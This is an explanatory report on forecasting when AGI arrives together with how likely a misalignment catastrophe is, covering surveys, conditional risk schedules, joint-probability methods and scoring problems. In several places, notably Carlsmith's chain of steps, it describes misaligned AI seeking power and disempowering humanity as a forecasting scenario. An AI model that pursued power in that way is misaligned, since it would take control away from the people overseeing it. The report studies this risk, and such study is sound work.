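# Forecasting when advanced AI arrives and whether it is aligned as one joint question

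## What does it mean to forecast arrival and outcome together?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually give a date, or a range of dates, for when machines will match or pass human ability across most kinds of mental work, and a probability that their arrival ends in disaster. Researchers have gathered both since the 1970s, and now use surveys, prediction platforms and models of growing computing power. They have seldom asked how likely disaster is if the machines arrive in 2030, and how likely it is if they arrive in 2060. Two forecasters can give the same date and the same overall probability even if one thinks the danger shrinks with time and the other thinks it grows, and a reader who has only those two numbers cannot tell that they disagree.

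### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The arrival time is the date AI first reaches a stated level. A forecaster has to name the level because AGI and superintelligence may come decades apart. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom collected 170 responses from AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching roughly human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

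The alignment outcome is whether the arriving AI does what people intend or causes an existential catastrophe through misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not want it to have. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This two-way split is coarse, since a misaligned system might do limited damage before someone stops it, and an obedient one might serve a tyrant. This report starts with it because most published estimates take roughly this form.

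### Different yardsticks

Combining a date from one survey with a risk from another is difficult because the surveys measured different things. Definitions can differ even when surveys use the same label. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used the same term for machines that can do all tasks better and more cheaply than humans.

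Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the higher bar, under which machines must do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such high-level machine intelligence by 2047. They asked other respondents a nearly identical question, when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should fall close together. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap, though they suspect that much of it is an effect of wording. The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years off when respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and 34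 years off when they had to name a probability for a given year.

More recent surveys use tighter but differing definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050.

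A few months earlier, 59 people at a summit on existential risk had answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. It defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work, and the median forecast was 2033. Some respondents said robotics had made their dates later. The definition that required physical work still got the earlier date, presumably because the two groups of respondents were so different. The effect of the definition alone is easier to see on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, where the forecasts in July 2026 were September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" one.

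A forecast of when AI arrives also needs to specify which event it dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workflows use it widely; and when its effects on the economy or security become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are dating different events. The choice matters for a joint forecast because a misaligned system could do harm while still inside the laboratory, so the date of widespread use is the wrong one to pair with that risk.

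Definitions of the bad outcome vary at least as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that some people use the word to mean existential catastrophe, others extinction and others permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues tested three wordings on separate groups. Asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median respondent said 5%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of those ways combined. The higher median for the narrower event suggests that these answers are only rough estimates.

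The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) instead defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This includes an AI-caused pandemic that killed a billion people, even if civilisation recovered, but excludes a permanent takeover that killed no one. The summit survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from *any* cause, and the median answer was 25%. Respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One excluded any future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind are around. In a comment on an earlier survey post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who keeps a database of such estimates warned that most of them "aren't directly comparable".

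Put the panel's 2050 beside the summit's 25%, then, and the pair describes nobody's beliefs.

### Marginal, conditional and joint forecasts

Even if one careful person answered both questions using the same definitions, the two numbers would not be a joint forecast.

A marginal forecast is a probability for one quantity alone, such as the arrival date, with the other left out of account. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AI arrives in a stated period. A joint forecast gives a probability for every combination of period and outcome: early and safe, early and catastrophic, late and safe, and so on. One identity ties them together:

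P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival in period) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period)

The sign Σ means "add up over all periods", and the upright bar means "given". The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every case, including the one in which AGI never arrives. That case adds nothing to the risk, because AI that never arrives cannot be misaligned. The overall risk is therefore an average of the conditional risks, weighted by how likely each period is. The joint forecast gives both marginals by addition, but it cannot be recovered from them without further information.

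A forecaster who is sure that AGI will come, gives even odds on whether it comes early or late, and puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 30% could hold any of at least three quite different views.

| View | Risk if early | Risk if late | P(early and catastrophe) | P(late and catastrophe) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date makes no difference | 30% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
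| Early arrival is worse | 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Late arrival is worse | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

All three people would give identical answers to a survey that covered only when advanced AI will arrive and how bad it will be, even though one of them thinks late arrival is five times as safe as early arrival and another thinks it is five times as dangerous.

Forecasts that agree on a 0.5 chance of early AGI and a 0.3 chance of catastrophe can still differ widely on how the risk depends on timing. Let *x* be the probability that AGI comes early *and* ends in catastrophe. A combination of two events cannot be more likely than either event alone, so *x* is at most 0.3. It can be as low as 0, because 0.5 and 0.3 add up to less than 1 and the two events therefore need not overlap. Dividing *x* by the 0.5 chance of early arrival gives the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes early,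 which can be anything from 0 to 60%. The risk if it comes late is (0.3 − *x*) / 0.5, so the two risks always add up to 60%.

The general rule, for any two events A and B, is

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. George Boole had worked out the essentials in 1854. The marginals alone don't give a narrower range, because every value within the bounds fits some coherent set of beliefs with those marginals.

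When one period is much more likely than the other, the bounds tighten, but only for the risk in the likelier period. If the same forecaster gave early arrival 90% instead of 50%, *x* would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and the risk for early arrival between about 22% and 33%. The risk for late arrival could still be anything from 0 to 100%, and that is the risk someone hoping to postpone AGI would want to know. Dividing time into more periods leaves the joint forecast even less constrained. With two periods, one number remains free once the marginals are fixed; with five periods, four do.

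Multiplying the probability of early arrival by the probability of catastrophe gives the probability of both only if the date carries no information about the outcome, as in the top row of the table. In that case, the chance of early arrival with catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15%. A forecaster who multiplies by default is assuming that the date and outcome are unrelated, perhaps without noticing.

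### How "when" and "how bad" came apart

Nobody seems to have decided to keep the two questions separate. The separation comes partly from how the surveys were designed. Müller and Bostrom wanted a high response rate, so they kept to four substantive questions with simple answers, and they tried to word these so that readers could compare the results with earlier polls. One such poll, which Donald Michie reported in 1973, had already asked 67 British and American computer scientists, in separate questions, how many years remained until adult-level machine intelligence and how serious the risk of a machine "takeover" was. Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run impact told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist", without giving a date. Grace and colleagues used the same assumption a decade later in a series of surveys designed to track how opinion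 changes between rounds, which is a good reason to keep the wording the same.

Both teams asked for arrival dates assuming that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the dates exclude worlds where, for example, a major war sets research back. The impact question covers any arrival, whether next year or in three centuries. Strictly speaking, neither answer is the marginal that the identity above requires.

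Specialisation also helped separate the question of when advanced AI arrives from the question of whether it is aligned. Models that project computing power forward to some threshold estimate a date but not an outcome, while people who study misalignment mostly argue about whether it will happen, whatever the year. Funders divided the questions in the same way. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, offered prizes of $500,000 for analysis that would shift its probabilities far enough, and it listed them separately: 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for a misalignment catastrophe given AGI by 2070. A year later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or on the probability of existential catastrophe through loss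 of control, given AGI by 2070. The rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) told entrants to address one of the questions, "not both".

The risk figure in these contests is conditional on AGI arriving by a given date, which is an improvement on "at some point", but "by 2070" still covers nearly half a century of possible arrivals. The Future Fund gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between the fund's 20% for 2043 and its 60% for 2100. If it was 40%, half of the cases with AGI by 2070 would have AGI by 2043, and an average risk of 15% would be compatible with any risk from 0 to 30% for that earlier half.

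McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observed that researchers had apparently done much more work on estimating when advanced AI would arrive than on how the date affects the risk. Some forecasters have since estimated the risk separately for each arrival period, for instance on a Metaculus question opened in 2022. Sarma and colleagues still saw a gap in 2026. They argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone does not tell them what their choices would change, and they want forecasters to ask conditional questions instead.

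### Two expectations about lateness

Many people expect advanced AI to be safer if it arrives later. The reason they mention most is that delaying superintelligence would, as McAleese notes, give humanity longer to work on alignment before it needs the answer. Governments and the public would also have longer to adapt, and both the optimists and the pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said that fast progress raises risk because it shortens that time. Slower progress also gives rival companies and states more time to reach agreements, and allows more time for warning events, which are accidents bad enough to prompt protective rules but not so bad that humanity can't recover.

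Others expect later arrival to be more dangerous. Chips and data centres may go on accumulating while frontier AI stands still, which creates a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but isn't yet used for the most advanced systems. Capability can jump once someone does use it, and takeoff, the passage from roughly human level to far beyond it, may leave little time to correct mistakes. More companies and countries may also be able to build AGI by then, so a careful leader could lose its lead and everyone could race. McAleese adds that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, so a longer wait means longer exposure to them. This background risk adds to the total risk of waiting but doesn't make the AI less likely to be aligned. Conditional risk could also fall for fifteen years while research catches up, then rise as the overhang and the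 number of competitors grow.

News that AI will arrive late may be evidence of something else that itself affects the risk, such as the technology being harder to build than expected. A treaty or a chip shortage could delay AI by just as many years without changing that difficulty. The risk after a deliberate delay may therefore differ from the risk conditional on late arrival in a joint forecast.

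## What risk do forecasters assign to each arrival date?

Very few people have published a probability of catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive. Eli Lifland seems to have been the first, in *Forecasting thread* (2022). He knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with when AGI arrives, so he posted his own numbers and invited others to add theirs. A Metaculus question followed within a month, and these two sets of figures are still the most direct answers available.

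### Two schedules of risk

Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the other 50% among three routes to success. He gave 10% to worlds where alignment is fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough. He gave 20% to worlds where researchers solve alignment mostly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones. He gave the last 20% to worlds where the technical work succeeds because governments or companies slow AI development, which gives researchers a long period with systems that are useful to study but can't yet cause a catastrophe.

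Extra years matter mainly for the route that relies on technical work, since they give researchers more time and let more people enter the field. He had doubts even about this, because a later date might mean less time spent with strong systems. If alignment is easy, the date hardly matters. He wasn't sure whether delay helps or hurts the route that relies on coordination. Delay probably brings more warning events, but by then the leading companies might not care about alignment at all.

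He then turned these intuitions "very roughly" into a risk for each period, from 65% if AGI arrives before 2025 down to 45% if it arrives after 2060, falling five points with each successive period. The chance of success therefore rises from 35% to 55%. If easy alignment contributes 10 points regardless of the date, the combined contribution of the other two routes must rise from 25 points to 45. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

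Lifland's post doesn't define AGI, and a reader asked which definition he was using. His arrival probabilities add up to 100%, so he either assumed AGI will arrive eventually or included the possibility that it never does in "after 2060". The 45% risk he gives for that period can't apply if AGI never arrives.

The Metaculus question, opened in October 2022, uses the same boundaries, except that its last period ends at the end of 2099. In November 2025 its page showed risks of 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%. These were in a column headed "My Prediction", so they may not be the median of the site's forecasters, and it is safer to treat them as one more schedule than as a crowd forecast.

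The two schedules give fairly similar risks for AGI that arrives between 2025 and 2030, at 60% and 50%, but they differ by a factor of three for arrival after 2060. Most of the disagreement is over how much additional time reduces the risk.

### What happens when the dates move

The overall risk depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in each period. The table compares the weights Lifland used in 2022 with an invented set for someone who expects AGI much sooner.

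| AGI arrives | Risk (Lifland) | Risk (Metaculus) | Weight (Lifland, 2022) | Weight (sooner, illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 50% | 8% | 40% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 15% | 38% | 5% |
| **Total with 2022 weights** | 50% | 22% | | |
| **Total with sooner weights** | 56% | 35% | | |

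Lifland's total is 50.45%, which he took as a sign that his numbers were consistent. Shifting the weights toward earlier arrival dates raises his total by about five and a half percentage points. The same shift raises the Metaculus total by almost thirteen points.

The total moves only when probability crosses a boundary at which the risk changes:

change in total risk = Σ (drop in risk at a boundary) × (rise in the chance that AGI arrives before that boundary)

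Under the sooner weights, the chance of AGI before 2030 rises by 31 points, from 9% to 40%. The chance of AGI before 2040 rises by 48 points and before 2060 by 33, while the chance before 2025 falls by one. Lifland's risk drops by five points at every boundary, so his total risk rises by 5 × (0.31 + 0.48 + 0.33 − 0.01) = 5.55 points. The Metaculus risk drops by 22 points at 2030, which adds 22 × 0.31 = 6.8 points to the total. The 12-point drop at 2040 adds 5.8, and the one-point drop at 2060 adds 0.3. If a forecaster assigns the same risk to every arrival date, changing the weights doesn't change the total.

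Whatever arrival dates are assumed, the schedule also keeps Lifland's total risk between 45% and 65% and the Metaculus total between 15% and 50%. The gap between the two totals shrinks from 28 percentage points to 21 as the dates move earlier, so two people can come closer to agreeing on overall risk without learning anything new about alignment.

This arithmetic holds each conditional risk fixed while the weights change, which is a strong assumption. The evidence that persuaded someone AGI is near, such as the behaviour of the newest models, may also change how dangerous they think it is. But the calculation shows how much a shift in dates alone could change the overall risk.

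Forecasters had good reason to move their dates earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and not by much.

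Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

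Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same group was about right on a test of AI research skills but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. None of this tests forecasts of AGI itself. The record supports earlier dates for what AI can do in the laboratory much more strongly than for its effects on the economy.

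Some forecasters now expect AGI much earlier than Lifland's 2022 weights imply, but others do not. Those weights give AGI even odds of arriving by about 2050, which is also the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in spring 2026. The illustrative weights put even odds at about 2032, a year before the median at the summit on existential risk. The definitions differ, but each set of weights roughly matches what some informed group believes today. On the Metaculus schedule, switching between the two sets of weights changes catastrophe risk by 13 percentage points.

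### Newer forecasts

Most of the forecasts from 2025 and 2026 estimate the risk for something close to an arrival date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate, for two scenarios, the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

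| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These median expert forecasts put the risk five times as high for early arrival, but their fixed deadline of 2100 could explain some of that gap. In the slow world, AI of that strength may arrive in 2070, leaving only thirty years for things to go wrong before the deadline, or it may not arrive this century at all. Suppose the risk were a flat 10% whenever such AI arrived. If the slow world had a one-in-five chance of getting it by 2100, the risk by that date would be 2%, which matches the panel's forecast, even though later arrival would be no safer. One in five is probably too low, since the panel's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, so part of the gap may well reflect a belief that speed is dangerous. The two numbers aren't enough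 to tell how large that part is.

Multiplying each scenario's percentage by its conditional risk to get one total is also awkward, because the percentages are forecasts of how panelists will vote rather than probabilities of the scenarios. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) quotes it, the question was what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A panelist who was certain of an outcome halfway between slow and moderate might answer 50% for each. The institute had reported that its panel gave the slow scenario a 28% chance, but it agreed to correct the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected that this wasn't the probability of the scenario as described.

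The blogger Scott Alexander estimates how risk varies with preparation rather than with arrival date. In *My AI Opinions* he gives AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts risk separately, without linking it to these dates. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity and, if they don't, a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, for a total of 44%. He also estimates that a really good alignment team, with plenty of computing power and years to work, would face 20 percentage points less risk than a mediocre team rushed by its company. Lifland's risk estimates happen to span the same 20 points between arrival before 2025 and arrival after 2060. Turning Alexander's figure into a risk for each date would also require estimating how likely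 the good team is if AGI arrives in, for example, 2028 or 2045.

The Metaculus totals of 22% and 35% are also much higher than a related estimate on the same site. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the site's mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, which stood at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The totals are at least seven times AI's share. An existential catastrophe can leave people alive, so the figures needn't match, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

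### Ways of obtaining a joint forecast

Asking for the risk in each arrival period, as Lifland did, is the simplest method. It allows any pattern of risk, including one that falls for a while and then rises, and the forecaster can check the weighted total against a separate overall estimate. However, it requires people to think in dates, whereas Lifland thought in routes to success and then translated those into dates. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* discusses the common practice of comparing people's views by asking them many conditional questions about the same final outcome and seeing which conditions matter most to each person.

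For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would shift the estimate and said by how much. The team turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions, cut them to a short list, and had eight superforecasters and eleven experts answer some or all of the shortlisted questions.

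Questions were ranked by value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's mind. A question scores low if it is about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that wouldn't change the forecast. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

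One of the popular questions tested for comparison was whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The eight superforecasters gave this a 53% chance on average, and their estimate of extinction risk was the same if it happened. The four experts who answered gave it 60%, and their estimate of the risk was 1.4 times as high if it happened. Applied to the expert group's average risk of 16.8%, that multiplier gives about 23.5% with parity before 2040. The risk without parity by then must be about 7% for the weighted average to remain 16.8%. That would be a steeper schedule than Lifland's, but it rests on four people's answers and shares the problem of the fixed deadline in 2100.

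Answers to another question show how easily arrival and alignment get mixed up. Experts multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 when told to suppose that no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect the superforecasters took this condition to mean that there was probably no AGI of any kind. The experts apparently pictured AGI that had arrived but was misaligned.

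Building a full joint forecast is more work. The team chose four warning signs, which can combine in 16 ways, and asked seven of the superforecasters for the probability of each combination and the extinction risk if it occurred. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed each person the overall risk their answers implied. That risk averaged 0.94%, against 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two people accounted for the change, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to events in the meantime or to the exercise itself. If it was the exercise, then asking a joint question can change people's overall risk estimates as well as add detail that separate questions leave out.

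Engineers use structured expert judgement, a family of methods, to assess risks with little data. Under this approach, forecasters can be asked directly how strongly date and safety are related. They estimate the probability that, of two possible futures drawn at random, the one in which AGI arrives later is also the safer one. An answer of one half means no connection. Doubling the answer and subtracting one gives a rank correlation, which runs from −1, if later is always more dangerous, to +1, if later is always safer.

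An analyst then needs a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into its separate distributions, called marginals, and a copula. The copula is therefore what is missing when someone publishes a date and a risk separately. Suppose the forecaster who gives even odds of early or late arrival and a 30% chance of catastrophe also thinks that, of two possible futures picked at random, the later one is safer two times in three. If the analyst uses the most common copula, the Gaussian, which is based on the bell curve, and counts the least safe 30% of futures as catastrophes, the risk is about 44% for early arrival and 16% for late.

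That is a lot to infer from one question, and some of it comes from the analyst rather than the forecaster. The bell-curve copula only allows risk to keep rising or keep falling with time, so a forecaster who expects fifteen years of improvement followed by a dangerous overhang might well answer "one half" and appear to think that timing is irrelevant. Structured methods also often give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record at predicting AGI.

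### When steps depend on each other

Some researchers estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report. He gave 65% to the relevant kind of AI becoming feasible by 2070 and 80% to strong incentives to build it. He then gave 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy, 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to this growing until nearly everyone is disempowered, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

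The probabilities can be multiplied because each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Dividing by the probability of the first step gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is feasible by 2070. This single figure covers a period of almost fifty years, so it doesn't show whether arrival in 2030 would be riskier than arrival in 2065.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe goes wrong when someone estimates the steps separately, as if they were independent. The arrival date is one of the most likely things to connect them. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and a catastrophe requires both that the AI is misaligned and that people fail to correct it in time. Each step has a 70% chance if AGI comes early and a 10% chance if it comes late. Averaged over the two dates, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying gives 16%. But the chance that both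 happen is 49% if AGI comes early and 1% if it comes late, so the true figure is the average of those, 25%.

A forecaster who answers the second question correctly would also reach 25%, but the reasoning is easy to miss. If the AI is misaligned, it probably arrived early, so people probably had little time to prepare, and the chance that they fail to correct it is 62.5% rather than 40%. Even when the forecaster gets this right, the total doesn't show that the risk is 49% in one period and 1% in the other. Making the date a separate branch of the model, and estimating both steps within each branch, avoids the error and shows the risk for each period.

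It also multiplies the number of estimates needed, and for many models people haven't supplied even the basic ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* models extinction in four steps, and its researchers knew of no expert estimates for any of the four probabilities.

AI systems may take over some of this work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Ten yes-or-no variables combine in 1,024 ways, which is too many to ask a person to work through, but an AI could do it for somewhat more money. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the AI models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought current models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Good forecasters,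 both human and AI, have also underestimated the speed of progress more consistently in AI than in any other subject. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Why nobody can score the answers

Forecasting sites reward accuracy with rules such as the Brier score. It takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and states *q* expects a penalty of

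*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be around to apply the penalty in the first term. Only (1 − *p*)*q*² remains, and it is smallest when *q* is zero. A forecaster who believes extinction has a 50% chance, but cares only about their score, should therefore report 0%.

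In October 2024, 70 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. Many low answers and a few very high ones would produce that pattern. Some forecasters may have answered low to improve their scores, since nobody would be left to lose points if humans went extinct, although honest disagreement would look much the same. Asking about catastrophes that leave survivors would only partly fix this incentive, because forecasters whom AI had permanently disempowered would have little reason to care about their scores.

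A conditional question is void if its condition fails, and a prediction market then has to refund its traders. Alexander gives this as one reason markets have been slow to offer such questions. AGI did not arrive before 2025, so no evidence will ever help decide whether 65% or 50% was the better estimate for that period.

AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so at most one figure in each schedule will ever be tested. Suppose it arrives in 2035 and all goes well. Lifland's figure implied a 45% chance of a good outcome given that date, and the Metaculus figure implied 72%, so the result would favour the Metaculus figure by only 1.6 to 1. It would be even weaker evidence about the slope of risk across arrival dates, because no one could also observe how AGI would have gone in 2055. Someone deciding whether to delay AGI most needs to know that slope, but no scoring rule can test it directly.

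*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters are scored on how well they predict one another's judgments. They can get their scores without waiting for the outcome, and an honest, well-informed estimate is a sensible guide to what other well-informed people will say. But if the whole group shares a mistake, forecasters score best by predicting that mistake.

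The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In the same tournament, the median expert had put that risk at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

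Such questions help more if forecasters say in advance how each answer would change their estimate of the risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) sets this up by pairing the extinction question with each of four earlier warning signs from the interviews. Once a sign appears or its deadline passes, readers can see whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would. That tests whether forecasters' beliefs are consistent and whether they foresaw the sign, but not whether the sign was linked to extinction.

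It can even be unclear whether an event should raise or lower the risk. Experts in the interview project nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk if, by 2030, AI systems had shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking or free movement. Will Aldred, a reader commenting on the summary by McCaslin and colleagues, found this surprising because such a scare might also push governments to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In a related study of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, a largely overlapping group had expected such events to lower the risk. The first of these questions resolve in 2030, and the team hopes to check whether forecasters then revise their estimates as they had said they would.

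## Do people who expect AI sooner also expect worse outcomes?

Many people have given a single arrival date for AGI and one overall estimate of its risk. In one influential group, those who expect AGI sooner are also more worried, but only slightly. This pattern is poor evidence on whether AGI would be safer if it came later.

### The summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees about their forecasts and priorities, and 59 people agreed to let them publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of existing was 2033. Respondents disagreed much more about risk than about timing. Their risk estimates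 ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine people at 70% or above, while half of their AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036 and none was later than 2045.

The correlation between AGI year and risk was −0.25, so people with later dates tended to give lower risks. About 6% of the variation in risk is associated with the date (the square of the correlation). The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and the best-fit line falls by about a quarter of that, or six points, for each standard deviation increase in the date. Someone guessing an attendee's risk estimate would typically be off by 24.2 points without knowing their date, and by 23.4 points after learning it.

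With 59 people, even this weak link is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the answers are consistent with a moderate link and, just barely, with none. The risk question also covered catastrophes from any cause. One respondent thought extinction would be hard to cause and was mostly thinking of the side effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so that person's estimate has little to do with whether AI is aligned.

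Attendees also rated, from −2 to +2, whether the field should put fewer or more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The average was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A commenter noted that the question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have pictured a fixed budget and given a negative score only because they thought something else was more neglected, so those who expected AGI later aren't necessarily less worried about misalignment.

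The same commenter also objected to how attendees were chosen, calling the group "heavily selected" for one cluster of views, which the commenter guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The commenter said the organisers invited people partly because they shared those views, gave them memos by the cluster's central figures, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

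Selection can also change the correlation itself. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to make AI safety their career. Those who do so anyway presumably think the danger is grave. If people who expect AGI late and think the risk is low mostly stay away, the correlation will look weaker among attendees than in the wider population. Social influence could have the opposite effect. If members of a community adopt early dates and high risk estimates together, the two will be more closely correlated than if each member had thought about them alone.

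### Differences between people and differences between dates

Even if a much larger and better survey confirmed that people who expect advanced AI later also give lower estimates of its risk, it wouldn't follow that any of them thinks later arrival is safer.

In a simplified example, AGI will come in either 2030 or 2045. One forecaster gives 2030 an 80% chance, and puts the risk at 40% if AGI comes then and 50% if it comes in 2045. Another gives 2045 an 80% chance, and puts the risk at 5% for 2030 and 15% for 2045.

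| Forecaster | Average arrival date | Risk if 2030 | Risk if 2045 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI early | 2033 | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Expects AGI late | 2042 | 5% | 15% | 13% |

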